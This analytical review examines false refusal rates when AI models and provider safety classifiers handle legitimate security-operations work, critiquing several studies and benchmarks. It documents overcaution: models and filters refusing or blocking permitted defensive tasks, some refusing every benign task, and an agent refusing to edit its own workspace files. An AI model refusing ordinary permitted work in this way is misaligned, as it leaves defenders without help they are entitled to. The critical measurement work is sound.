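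The model refused 23 of the 170 requests, or 13.5%. Six of those refusals were classifier errors and the other 17 were deliberate, so correcting every error would lower the rate only to 10%. Narrowing the margin would help with eight of the deliberate refusals but would let more harmful requests through. How far to narrow it depends on how an evaluator weighs the harm from those requests against the harm from the refusals. The remaining nine refusals would continue until the provider let this SOC's analysts do the work or revised its view of the risk.

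The three groups also affect a SOC differently. A team that knows its model won't write exploits can keep another tool ready for that job. An error is harder to plan for because the provider has told the team that the work is allowed, and the team may only discover that the model refuses it in the middle of an incident. Even if every refusal took the same time to work around, an error would probably do more damage than the other kinds of refusal.

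Outside evaluators will find it hard to distinguish errors from safety-margin blocks. Anthropic says that blocks on benign work are likely to come from the safety margin. In the danger-score example, a log request that scored 0.6 would get through if the provider raised its cut-off to 0.8, but one that scored 0.9 would not. Only the provider can see those scores. An outside evaluator should count both refusals as errors, because the provider's policy lists the work as allowed, and should ask the provider for the breakdown. If a provider publishes no categories, the evaluator can still count the legitimate requests it refused but will often have to guess why.

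### Who should label the requests

Published categories don't cover every case, so someone still has to decide how to classify the rest. One such case is the blocked exploit analysis that Hugging Face complained about. Anthropic's list covers malware reverse engineering and exploit development, but it has no entry for analysing an exploit that someone else has already used. An incident responder would probably classify that work as incident response, but a cautious labeller might object that anyone who fully understands an exploit has done most of the work needed to rebuild it.

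One person's answer isn't enough in such cases. Linder and colleagues found that their experts disagreed over how much skill it takes to extract data from NTDS.dit, the file that stores password data for a Windows network's users, and they recommend combining ratings from several people. But the combined rating alone would hide the disagreement, since a request accepted by two of three raters would look as clear as one accepted by all three.

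An evaluator should have at least three working practitioners label every request independently, ideally with different jobs, such as a SOC analyst, a malware specialist and a penetration tester. The labellers should see the facts of the case, including who had permission to do what, but not the model's reply, because knowing that a model refused could sway them. The set should include some requests that a model ought to refuse, so that labellers can't approve everything out of habit. Someone should then separately assign each request its category under the provider's policy, using a dated copy of that policy.

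The evaluator should also report how often the labellers agreed, and simple percentages can flatter them. Suppose two practitioners label 100 requests. Both say "serve" for 80 and "refuse" for 6, and they split on the other 14, with each being the stricter one seven times. They agree on 86%, which sounds good. But each said "serve" 87% of the time, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 0.87² + 0.13², or about 77%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

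kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.86 − 0.77) ÷ (1 − 0.77), or about 0.38 using the unrounded inputs, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more labellers.

Disputed requests belong in a separate group. Suppose the SOC in the earlier example had sent another 20 requests on which the practitioners couldn't agree, and the model refused 12 of them. Excluding these requests gives a false refusal rate of 13.5%. Counting them all as legitimate gives 35 refusals out of 190 requests, or 18.4%. The evaluator should publish both rates and, where possible, the disputed requests, so that readers with a different view of what defenders need can recalculate the rate.

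## How often are defenders refused?

The most direct evidence comes from Campbell and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, who found that three AI models from 2024 withheld help on 12.2% of requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Anthropic has since published several figures for its newer models, but most measure how often a safeguard intervenes across all customers, and none measures what share of legitimate defensive requests a current model refuses.

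### Requests from a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students keep live systems running while professionals attack them. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models at the event, along with the single reply to each. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used a phrase-matching program, which flagged 291 replies as refusals.

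| Requests | Share flagged as refused |
|---|---|
| **All 2,390** | 12.2% |
| **By model** | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| **By task** | |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| **By wording** | |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
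| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a stated authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a stated authorisation | 11.6% |

This study's main advantage is that its requests came from people who were under attack and short of time, whereas many tests of refusal use questions that researchers invent. But the study's researchers treated every request as legitimate because of where it came from, without checking each one, so a student who was refused an attack tool would count as a refused defender.

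The comparison between models may not be fair. If each request had gone to all three models, the number of replies would be a multiple of three, and 2,390 is not. It seems more likely that each request went to only one model. In that case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have refused three times as often as Llama partly because it received different requests.

In their methods section, Campbell and colleagues also describe a plan to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they report no result. The comparison would have come close to measuring operational cost, because it could have shown whether teams that were refused more often defended their systems less well.

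### Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation

Campbell and colleagues searched the requests for eleven words that attackers often use, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "dump". Models refused requests containing at least one of these words 2.72 times as often as the rest. The requests came from different students and weren't matched in pairs, though the researchers call the two groups "semantically equivalent", meaning that they ask for the same things in different words. Someone who writes "payload" is probably asking for something riskier than someone who doesn't, so some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the wording.

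A proper test would send each request to the same model twice, once as written and once with the attack vocabulary replaced. An appendix describes rewording requests to remove offensive terms, but the instruction printed there removes only claims of authorisation and keeps the technical vocabulary. The paper's only rewording result concerns authorisation.

The paper doesn't give the size of the vocabulary group, but we can infer it from the percentages. The overall rate of 12.18% must be an average of 30.5% and 11.2%, weighted by the size of each group:

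share with attack vocabulary = (12.18 − 11.2) ÷ (30.5 − 11.2) ≈ 0.05.

Five per cent of 2,390 is about 120 requests. The whole numbers that fit best are 36 refusals among 118 requests with the vocabulary, and 255 among the other 2,272. Requests with the vocabulary were therefore refused more often, but about 88% of the refusals followed requests that contained none of the eleven words.

The same method shows how little evidence lies behind the 50% refusal rate for requests that combined attack vocabulary with a stated authorisation. That rate and the 28.7% for attack vocabulary alone must average to 30.5%:

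share that also state an authorisation = (30.5 − 28.7) ÷ (50.0 − 28.7) ≈ 0.08.

That is about 10 of the 118 requests, and models refused five of those 10. One more or one fewer refusal would have changed the rate by 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%, which includes 28.7%. Ten requests are too few to show that claiming permission makes a model more likely to refuse requests that contain attack vocabulary.

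The broader result on authorisation rests on more requests. By the same arithmetic, about 135 requests stated an authorisation, and models refused about 29 of them. Without the ten fragile cases, they refused roughly 24 of 125, or 19%, still well above the rate for requests that stated none.

It is less clear whether these students were claiming permission. The program counted explicit phrases such as "blue team" and "authorized", but it also counted "our network", "pentest" and "competition". It would put a student who asked how to protect "our network" in the authorisation group even if the student hadn't claimed permission. A student who mentioned a "pentest" might have been asking for help with an attack technique, which a model could refuse for that reason alone.

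Part of the fall from 21.8% to 13.7% after rewording may also come from the method. Campbell and colleagues write that they reworded the requests that models had refused. If they left the others alone, the rate could only fall or stay the same. A model's replies also vary between attempts, so some of the refused requests would probably have succeeded on a second try without rewording. To separate these effects, an evaluator would need to resend the refused requests unchanged and reword the answered ones too.

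Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from different kinds of information about a request. They scored each predictor by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| The request's overall meaning, as a language model represents it | 0.827 |
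| Which model received the request | 0.623 |
| Attack vocabulary and authorisation | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

The wording features predicted refusals little better than guessing, while the overall meaning of the request predicted them well. The researchers conclude that models react to a request's resemblance to harmful material rather than to single words. This fits the small size of the vocabulary group. It also makes the finding harder to use, because a SOC can't tell its analysts to avoid a subject the way it can tell them to avoid a word.

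In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post on the study, Campbell (2026) adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way. That would be good news for incident responders, but Campbell gives no numbers and writes that the effect disappeared when the request included attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

### How many of the flagged replies were refusals?

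Some of the phrases the program searched for, such as "I can't help", nearly always mean a refusal. Others, such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", are warnings that can easily appear in a helpful answer. For example, if an analyst asked what a script does and was told that line 14 opens a potentially malicious connection, the program would record that helpful answer as a refusal.

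To check the program, three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and settled disagreements by majority vote. The program's labels matched theirs on 80% of the replies, but it flagged 50% as refusals, while the researchers flagged 35%. That means the program flagged 100 replies, 30 more than the researchers, and the two sets of labels differed on 40. So the program must have flagged 35 replies that the researchers didn't, and missed five that they did.

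| | Program flagged it | Program didn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People called it a refusal** | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| **People called it an answer** | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Only 65% of the flagged replies were refusals, and 5% of the unflagged replies were refusals that the program missed.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published rates are upper bounds, since the program flagged more replies than people did. This assumes that the 200 replies were typical of the whole dataset, which they can't have been. The program flagged 12.2% of all replies, so a random sample of 200 would have contained about 24 flagged replies, but this one contained 100. The researchers call the sample random, but they most likely deliberately drew half of it from flagged replies and half from unflagged ones.

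If the sample was balanced in this way, the two error rates can be applied to the full dataset:

- flagged replies that were refusals: 291 × 0.65 ≈ 189
- unflagged replies that were refusals: 2,099 × 0.05 ≈ 105
- corrected total: 294 refusals, or 12.3%.

The corrected total is almost the same as the published one because the program's two kinds of error happen to cancel out. The corrected total depends heavily on the miss rate, which applies to many replies but is based on five cases. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which would put the corrected total between about 9% and 18%. "Roughly one in eight" is a fair summary for these models, but the estimate is too uncertain for the decimal place to mean much.

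The ranking of tasks is less reliable than the total. In the table below, the middle column gives the published rates, and the last column gives the rates adjusted on the assumption that the program made the same errors on every task.

| Task | Published rate | Corrected rate, if errors were equal across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **System hardening** | 43.8% | 31% |
| **Malware analysis** | 34.3% | 26% |
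| **Vulnerability assessment** | 22.7% | 19% |
| **Incident response** | 18.9% | 16% |
| **Log analysis** | 0% | 5% |

The tasks stay in the same order, though the gaps shrink. But the error rates probably differed between tasks. A good answer about malware is more likely to include "potentially malicious" than an answer about firewall rules, and good hardening advice often explains that an open service "could be used for" an attack. Suppose only 40% of the flagged malware replies were refusals, compared with 90% of the flagged incident-response replies, with the same 5% of misses in both. The corrected rates would be 17% for malware analysis and 21% for incident response, reversing their order. The 40% and 90% figures are invented, but the validation doesn't rule them out because it doesn't break down the errors by task.

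The zero for log analysis is some evidence against this worry, since good answers about logs should also mention potentially malicious activity. But the zero may also reflect very few requests, because the program assigned each request to the first matching task on its list, and log analysis came last. A request about malware in a log, for example, counted as malware analysis.

The other groups may be small as well. A refusal rate of 43.8% could come from 7 refusals in 16 requests, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 70%, or from 140 in 320, with an interval of about 38% to 49%. The low AUC for task type suggests that high-refusal tasks made up a small part of the data, because task type would otherwise have predicted refusals much better.

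It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes degraded answers. According to the paper, it does, but in the later post Campbell calls the same figure "outright refusal" and says the rate would rise if degraded answers were added. The printed list of phrases fits the post better, because it would miss a vague answer unless the answer came with an apology or a warning. The true share of unhelpful replies could therefore be higher than any of these figures.

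Any counting errors aside, the study tested models that are now two years old. Those models refused in the text of their replies, whereas separate classifiers do much of the blocking on Anthropic's current Fable models. The study is good evidence that over-refusal of defenders was common in 2024, but 12.2% isn't a reliable estimate for the model a SOC runs today.

### What Anthropic reports about its newer models

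When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that under 5% of sessions fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8. The Hacker News pointed out that this counts every fallback, including correct ones. The figure also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, as well as cybersecurity. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of all sessions interrupted by a mistaken fallback.

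The overall fallback rate doesn't cap the rate for defenders, who are a small part of Anthropic's customers. The table shows two invented sets of 10,000 sessions, both with an overall fallback rate of 4.35%.

| Type of session | Number | Fallbacks, scenario A | Fallbacks, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate defensive work the provider means to allow** | 400 | 240 | 20 |
| **Work the provider means to block** | 100 | 100 | 100 |
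| **Everything else** | 9,500 | 95 | 315 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 435 | 435 |
| **False refusal rate for defenders, by session** | | 60% | 5% |

Most defensive sessions trigger a fallback in scenario A and hardly any do in scenario B, yet Anthropic could truthfully publish "under 5%" in both cases.

Early reports from security professionals sound more like scenario A. Rob T. Lee of SANS told CSO that Fable 5 automatically sent routine incident response, detection and basic forensic work to Opus 4.8 during initial testing. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as writing that the model "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". We know of no reason for these experts to exaggerate, but people are more likely to post about a refusal than about an ordinary answer, and nobody counted how many requests they had sent.

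The "under 5%" figure also predates July's stricter classifier, so it may understate how often users encountered a fallback over the summer. Anthropic did not give a rate for the additional harmless requests that the stricter classifier blocks.

With Fable 5.1, interventions per session fell by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic also says that its cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. The two figures are easy to confuse, but interventions include correct blocks as well as false positives.

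Suppose 1,000 sessions used to contain 100 interventions, of which 70 were mistaken and 30 correct. Cutting the mistaken ones by 60% leaves 28. If the 30 correct ones continue, the total is 58, a fall of 42%. For the total to fall by 60% as well, the correct ones would have to drop from 30 to 12. They might have, because Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which removes some blocks that were correct under its old policy. Or nearly all the interventions may have been mistaken to begin with.

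Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a more useful test, on defensive coding. Anthropic took purely defensive sessions from traffic to two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and measured how many of them each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Because using only defensive sessions largely excludes correct blocks, the result is much closer to a false refusal rate than any count of interventions.

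The sample may still understate how often defenders would be refused in real SOC work. It measures defensive coding, and the system card lists incident response and containment alongside secure programming without giving separate results. The sample also contains only requests that people chose to send to Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Analysts who had learned that Claude wouldn't help with malware might have taken that work elsewhere, so their requests would be missing.

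A filter can refuse fewer defenders by refusing less of everything, so this test needs to be paired with one that measures whether prohibited requests are blocked. Sonnet 5 had a low block rate on this test, but its safeguards did not catch every prohibited request in a separate test of searching compiled programs for flaws, which Anthropic intends to block.

The further 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 comes from early testing across Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork. Pogorelec reports that biology blocks fell by about 40% in the same testing, and all blocks together by about 55%. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, the three percentages show how Fable 5.1's blocks were divided:

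cybersecurity share = (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75.

About three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1 would then have concerned cybersecurity. This is a rough inference from rounded numbers, but it suggests that security work accounted for far more than its share of the blocks.

The two 60% falls cannot meaningfully be applied to the 5% figure to get a rate of 0.8% (5% × 0.4 × 0.4). The first fall is per Claude Code session, while the second covers three products. The 5% includes subjects other than cybersecurity and comes from before the July classifier.

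Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 taking over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's safeguards blocked. Each blocked task can lower the score by at most one task. If the safeguards explain the whole gap of 5.1 points, they must have blocked at least 5.1% of the tasks, and more if Opus 4.8 completed any of them. Some of the gap may be chance variation between runs. Still, unlike a block rate, this comparison can measure the work lost after fallback.

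System cards also report how often the model itself refuses harmless requests, but these numbers can mislead a security team. Anthropic describes very low over-refusal for Fable 5 in areas such as its general usage policy and user wellbeing. The cybersecurity classifiers are a separate layer, and they can regularly stop the model from handling security work even if the model itself almost never refuses. An evaluator has to count both the model's refusals and the classifiers' interventions.

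In *Claude Fable 5.1*, a post for a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents, Kelly quotes OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards "may occasionally flag legitimate activity", including long-running agent tasks and work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. OpenAI also expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. "Occasionally" could mean one request in fifty or one in five thousand, so the warning can't be compared with Anthropic's percentages.

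### Requests, sessions and users

Campbell and colleagues' 12.2% is a rate per request, and Anthropic's 5% is a rate per session. A session counts as affected if even one request in it triggers a block, so the longer the session, the higher the rate. If a filter blocks each request with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one block in a session of n requests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

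If 1% of requests are blocked, a 20-request session has an 18% chance of including at least one blocked request. If 5% of 20-request sessions are affected, only about 0.26% of requests are blocked. At the competition's 12.2% rate, a 20-request session would have a 93% chance of at least one refusal.

In practice, blocks aren't independent, because a case full of exploit code may trigger the filter repeatedly while a case about a stolen laptop never does. This clustering means that blocks affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, so an evaluator can't convert one rate into the other without the underlying records.

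Fallback complicates the count further because a chat stays on Opus 4.8 after a block, so one block can change which model answers many later requests. In a hypothetical SOC, 10 analysts hold a total of 200 sessions in a week, each with 20 requests. The filter triggers once in each of 16 sessions, held by four of the analysts. In each of those sessions, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked request and the next nine.

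| What the evaluator counts | Affected | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests that triggered a block** | 16 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| **Requests that the weaker model answered** | 160 | 4,000 | 4% |
| **Sessions with a block** | 16 | 200 | 8% |
| **Analysts who met a block** | 4 | 10 | 40% |

All four rates describe the same week, so a provider could quote 0.4% to reassure customers and a critic could quote 40%. The rate per analyst also rises with the length of the study, because anyone who uses the model for long enough will probably be blocked eventually.

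Sessions also vary in size, from a single question in a chat window to an agent working for hours and calling the model hundreds of times. If a SOC moved from chats to agents, its rate per session would probably rise even if the filter treated every request as before. A 60% fall per session in Claude Code is therefore weak evidence of any change for an analyst who pastes in one script at a time.

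Refusal rates per request can also mislead. An analyst who rewords a refused question twice before giving up adds three refusals to the count for one piece of work. The rate also shifts when people change what they ask. Suppose a team sends 100 malware questions in a month and the model refuses 30. The team stops asking the difficult ones, and the next month it sends only 20 easy questions, of which the model refuses one. The refusal rate has fallen from 30% to 5%, but the team now does most of its malware analysis by hand.

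The right denominator for a refusal rate depends on the question. To compare two safeguards, an evaluator should send both the same set of legitimate requests and report the share each refuses, because this removes differences in customers, session length and habits. To measure how often refusals disrupt a SOC, it makes more sense to count whole alerts or incidents. If a model refuses 2% of requests and refusals are independent, an investigation that needs 15 answers has about a 26% chance of meeting at least one refusal. The evaluator should also count cases where an analyst worked by hand because of an earlier refusal, even if nobody sent the model a request.

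## Do existing over-refusal benchmarks fit professional security work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or versions of the same model. Most over-refusal benchmarks consist of short general questions that look little like SOC work. A few from 2026 are much closer to that work, but none covers everything a security team would want to know.

### Seven tests of fit

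In the web server example, an analyst pastes a decoded script into a long conversation and asks what it does. A benchmark meant to predict whether a model will help would ideally pass seven tests.

1. **Real work.** The requests come from people doing the job. Researchers who invent requests tend to write the ones they expect a model to refuse.
2. **Real artefacts.** The input includes the logs, scripts or code that an analyst would attach, because filters screen those too.
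3. **Turns and tools.** The model works through several steps and can run searches or commands, so attack material builds up as it would in a real case.
4. **Role and permission.** The same task appears with different facts about who is asking and what they are allowed to do.
5. **Degraded answers.** The scoring catches replies that leave out the detail the task needs.
6. **Harmful counterparts.** Legitimate tasks have harmful versions that resemble them, so a model can't get a good result by answering everything.
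7. **Consequences.** A refusal that holds up containment counts for more than one that delays a report.

### General questions that sound dangerous

XSTest, from 2024, is the best-known early benchmark. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026). The safe prompts are meant to sound alarming. A typical one would ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. The score is the share of safe prompts the model refuses. Shen and colleagues calculate it twice, once with a language model as judge and once by matching phrases.

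OR-Bench applied the same idea on a larger scale by using language models to generate the prompts. An item in this style might ask which cleaning products give off poisonous fumes when mixed, so that the user can store them apart. Researchers still use both benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests models on 214 safe prompts from XSTest and a manually filtered set of 962 from OR-Bench, which covers ten sensitive subjects. It sorts the replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal.

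The later FalseReject dataset contains harmless questions that seem toxic, along with structured example answers, according to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026). Such a question might ask how thieves copy the signal from a car key, because the user wants a car that resists it. Shen and colleagues report that a safe answer to part of the question counts as a success. That is reasonable for a member of the public who wants general advice, but it could also count a degraded answer that is useless to an analyst as a success. OR-Bench's rule might label the same answer an indirect refusal.

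FORTRESS covers national security and public safety, with harmful prompts written by experts on subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark in English and Korean with a similar design, has 1,235 harmful prompts. Each comes with a harmless prompt that shares its keywords, and with up to seven yes-or-no questions for judging how harmful a reply is. The harmless counterpart to a question about spreading a toxic gas might be about how a hospital prepares for a gas leak. The pairing is useful because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts but fail all the harmless ones. However, a model's handling of questions about gas leaks is weak evidence of how it would handle a malicious script.

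*RefusalBench* (2026) uses groups of three biology prompts instead of pairs. Each group keeps the same task but varies the biological target and its risk classification. The prompts draw on public research databases. According to the benchmark's subtitle, refusal rate "misranks" models. A security version could ask a model to explain how a program starts itself after a reboot, first for an ordinary updater, then for adware and then for ransomware. If the model refused only the ransomware prompt, the evaluator would know that the type of program caused the refusal, rather than the phrasing.

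### The first false refusal rate for cybersecurity

Meta researchers brought this kind of testing to security in April 2024 with *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024). The paper defines the false refusal rate as the percentage of benign prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for prompts that are unsafe "due to that risk", in this case help with cyberattacks. This is narrower than the share of all legitimate requests refused, because it counts only refusals made for that reason, so an evaluator has to know why the model refused. If a model declines to scan a network because it has no network access, the analyst still doesn't get the scan, but the definition doesn't count this as a false refusal.

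The test uses what Bhatt and colleagues call borderline prompts, which may look malicious but are harmless. One ambiguous subject they mention is port scanning, which checks which services on a network accept connections. An administrator might run a scan to find a forgotten server. The researchers also tested requests for help with attacks, and found that many models of the time could refuse most of these while still answering most borderline prompts.

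The prompts are synthetic and lack the case material that accompanies an analyst's question. The finding is also two and a half years old and mostly concerns refusals by the models themselves, not classifier blocks.

### Requests for weapons and requests for knowledge

Many other security benchmarks report refusal rates, but a high rate is usually the desired result. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen public collections of prompts, released from 2023 to 2025, that test whether models refuse to write malicious code. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and differ in how they categorize malware and whether people, software or a language model label the replies. None of the thirteen reports Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of agreement for its refusal labels. Linder and colleagues similarly complain that earlier refusal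 benchmarks label prompts safe or unsafe without giving rules for the decision.

Young and Moody also argue that many collections mix two kinds of request. "Write a keylogger" asks for a working weapon, in this case a program that secretly records what someone types. "Explain how a keylogger works" asks for knowledge, which a defender needs at least as much as an attacker does. When a benchmark combines them,

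overall refusal rate = w × refusal rate for weapons + (1 − w) × refusal rate for knowledge,

where w is the share of prompts that ask for weapons.

Suppose model A refuses 90% of weapon requests and 10% of knowledge requests, and model B does the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both models refuse 50%. But a SOC could work well with model A, while model B would usually write malware and refuse to explain it. The combined rate also depends on the mix of requests. Model A would refuse 74% of a set with 80% weapon requests and 26% of a set with 20%, even though it behaves identically on both. We also can't say whether the combined rate should go up or down, because most people would want models to refuse more weapon requests and fewer knowledge requests.

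Young and Moody (2026) separated the two in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, using 3,133 prompts from four of the collections. Five language models, each from a different company, labelled every prompt as a request for code or for knowledge, and the researchers used the majority label. After some final checks, they kept 1,554 code prompts and 388 knowledge prompts. The models' labels agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.876), but nobody compared them with labels from human experts.

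The knowledge prompts are less useful to a SOC than the description suggests. All 388 come from a general collection of harmful requests, on subjects including insider trading and terrorism. The judges also labelled 1,125 prompts from a cybersecurity collection as knowledge, but the released set includes none of them. The bank therefore has no group of legitimate requests and can't measure over-refusal. It could supply the harmful requests for a better benchmark.

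Young and Moody's review cites their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, which refused harmful knowledge requests more often than requests for malicious code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Models may be more willing to refuse a question about terrorism than one about software, so these results don't establish that the gap also exists for security questions. If it does, models are withholding explanations from analysts while writing malware for attackers.

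### Agents that have to act

When a model works as an agent, it may over-refuse by not running a search or not locking an account. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) propose that agents inspect a target before deciding whether to help test its security. Agents would always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, and would always help with practice targets. In all other cases, the decision would depend on context, and they say most security work falls into this category.

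Their benchmark does include a benign condition. It consists of 20 simple practice websites, each with a deliberate flaw, running on the tester's own machine. The websites appear to the agent under the addresses of real organisations. An agent that looked closely could see that nothing real was at risk, so a refusal counts as a mistake. The researchers combine refusals with skill:

utility = share of flaws found × (1 − refusal rate).

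They measure skill separately, on the same websites with an obviously local address. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the benign tasks and had a utility of 74%, which implies that it found about 85% of the flaws in the tasks it accepted (0.74 ÷ 0.87). Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every benign task, so their utility was zero regardless of skill.

This does test over-refusal, but in an unusual case. An agent that sees a hospital's address has a fairly good reason to stop, and few analysts give a practice website such an address. Yet when the researchers placed the same types of flaw in pages from real production websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused, though other details may have differed between the two conditions. An evaluator who saw only the benign results would have thought the model very strict.

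*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) varies how risky a task looks and whether the agent has permission to do it. Its 4,000 tasks form 1,000 groups of four. A language model generated the tasks, and people checked their construction. Suppose an agent has to delete a list of user accounts. In a version that looks risky but is authorised, the list is full of administrators and the records show that their manager approved the deletion. In a version that looks routine but isn't authorised, the accounts have ordinary names but belong to another company. The agent should complete the first deletion and stop before carrying out the second.

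GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3 both avoided 99.5% of the unauthorised actions, but GPT-5.5 completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky, while Kimi K3 completed 58.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 40.4%. Kimi K3's result suggests that the other models could help more without becoming less safe.

An agent can fail a task by refusing it or by making an ordinary mistake, so Yang and colleagues look for evidence in the record of its actions before they call a failure an over-refusal. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorised tasks, while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%, so most of the original's failures probably came from caution rather than lack of skill. The uncensored version was also much worse at avoiding unauthorised actions, scoring 66.4% against the original's 97.4%.

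The benchmark's main weakness for a SOC is that a language model simulates the tools and their output, so a simulated log may lack the strings that would trigger a provider's filter. Its subjects also go well beyond cybersecurity.

Other agent benchmarks also have features that a SOC benchmark could use. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a model plays a cooperative employee who makes a legitimate request, answers the agent's questions and suggests whom to ask for approval. A SOC benchmark could test the same way whether an agent recovers once it learns more about the case. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses harmless tasks from the benchmark AgentHarm and reports the refusal rate separately from performance on the tasks the agent attempts. Separate results would help a SOC decide whether it needs different access or a better model.

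Some refusals appear only when an agent has files to work on. *1GC-7RC* (2026) reports that, during preparation of its research tasks for agents, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own workspace files for suspicious third-party code. It then refused to edit them until it had checked them for malware, and made no progress.

### Vulnerable software and attack logs

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full test of over-refusal in security. It covers 430 vulnerabilities, most of them from real software. For each one, agents had to find and explain the flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and write an exploit that does damage. For a flaw in the programming language PHP, for instance, a harmless request would be to explain which error the code fails to handle.

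The benchmark treats explanations as safe and exploits as risky. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to turn into an attack. Counting ratings of 1 and 2 as safe gives 587 safe requests (430 explanations and 157 proofs of concept) and 703 risky ones. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time, so a fair number of the labels are debatable.

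Five of the seven closed models refused all the risky requests, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Saebo and colleagues score each model with

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1.

A rule that answered every request for an explanation and refused everything else, without considering how dangerous a proof of concept is, would score 430 ÷ 587 + 1 − 1, or 0.733. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored slightly lower, at 0.724, because it refused five explanations as well as every proof of concept.

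The models also differ much more on requests for explanations than the range from 28% to 62% suggests. GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of the 430 explanation requests, or about 1%, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 209, or 49%. The second figure is an estimate. Opus 5.5 answered 37.6% of the safe requests, or about 221, and all of those must have been for explanations because it refused every proof of concept. Refusing a proof of concept may be a policy block, but Anthropic began to allow explanations of flaws in source code with Opus 5. If the same policy covered Opus 5.5 at the time of the test, the model wrongly refused roughly half of the explanation requests. An evaluator should report the two kinds of request separately.

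Nearly all the closed models' refusals (99.5%) came from the provider's filters or from fallbacks, rather than from the model declining in its own words. A benchmark that tests a model without its filters would miss almost all of them. The score also treats early and late refusals alike, even though GPT-6 Astra's were nearly always immediate and Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (pieces of text) before a refusal.

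Saebo and colleagues also tested introductions such as "I'm on the security engineering team" on 50 of the tasks. Three of the five models hardly changed. Opus 5.5 was less helpful with every introduction, answering between 37.0% and 50.7% of the safe requests, compared with 53.4% without one. Each model had one attempt at each of only 73 safe requests in this part, so the smaller differences could be chance.

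For a SOC, the benchmark has two important gaps. It covers finding and demonstrating vulnerabilities but not investigating an attack. It also stops when a provider switches to a fallback model, so it can't measure whether the weaker model would have completed the task.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on the first version of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), an investigation competition from the log-analysis company Splunk. In the exercise, attackers deface a fictional company's website and encrypt its files. Agents search the company's logs to answer questions such as which address scanned the website before the attack. They earn points for correct answers and lose some for each hint. Every model attempted the 31 questions three times, for 93 attempts per model. The researchers also ran 39 hacking challenges from the benchmark Cybench three times each.

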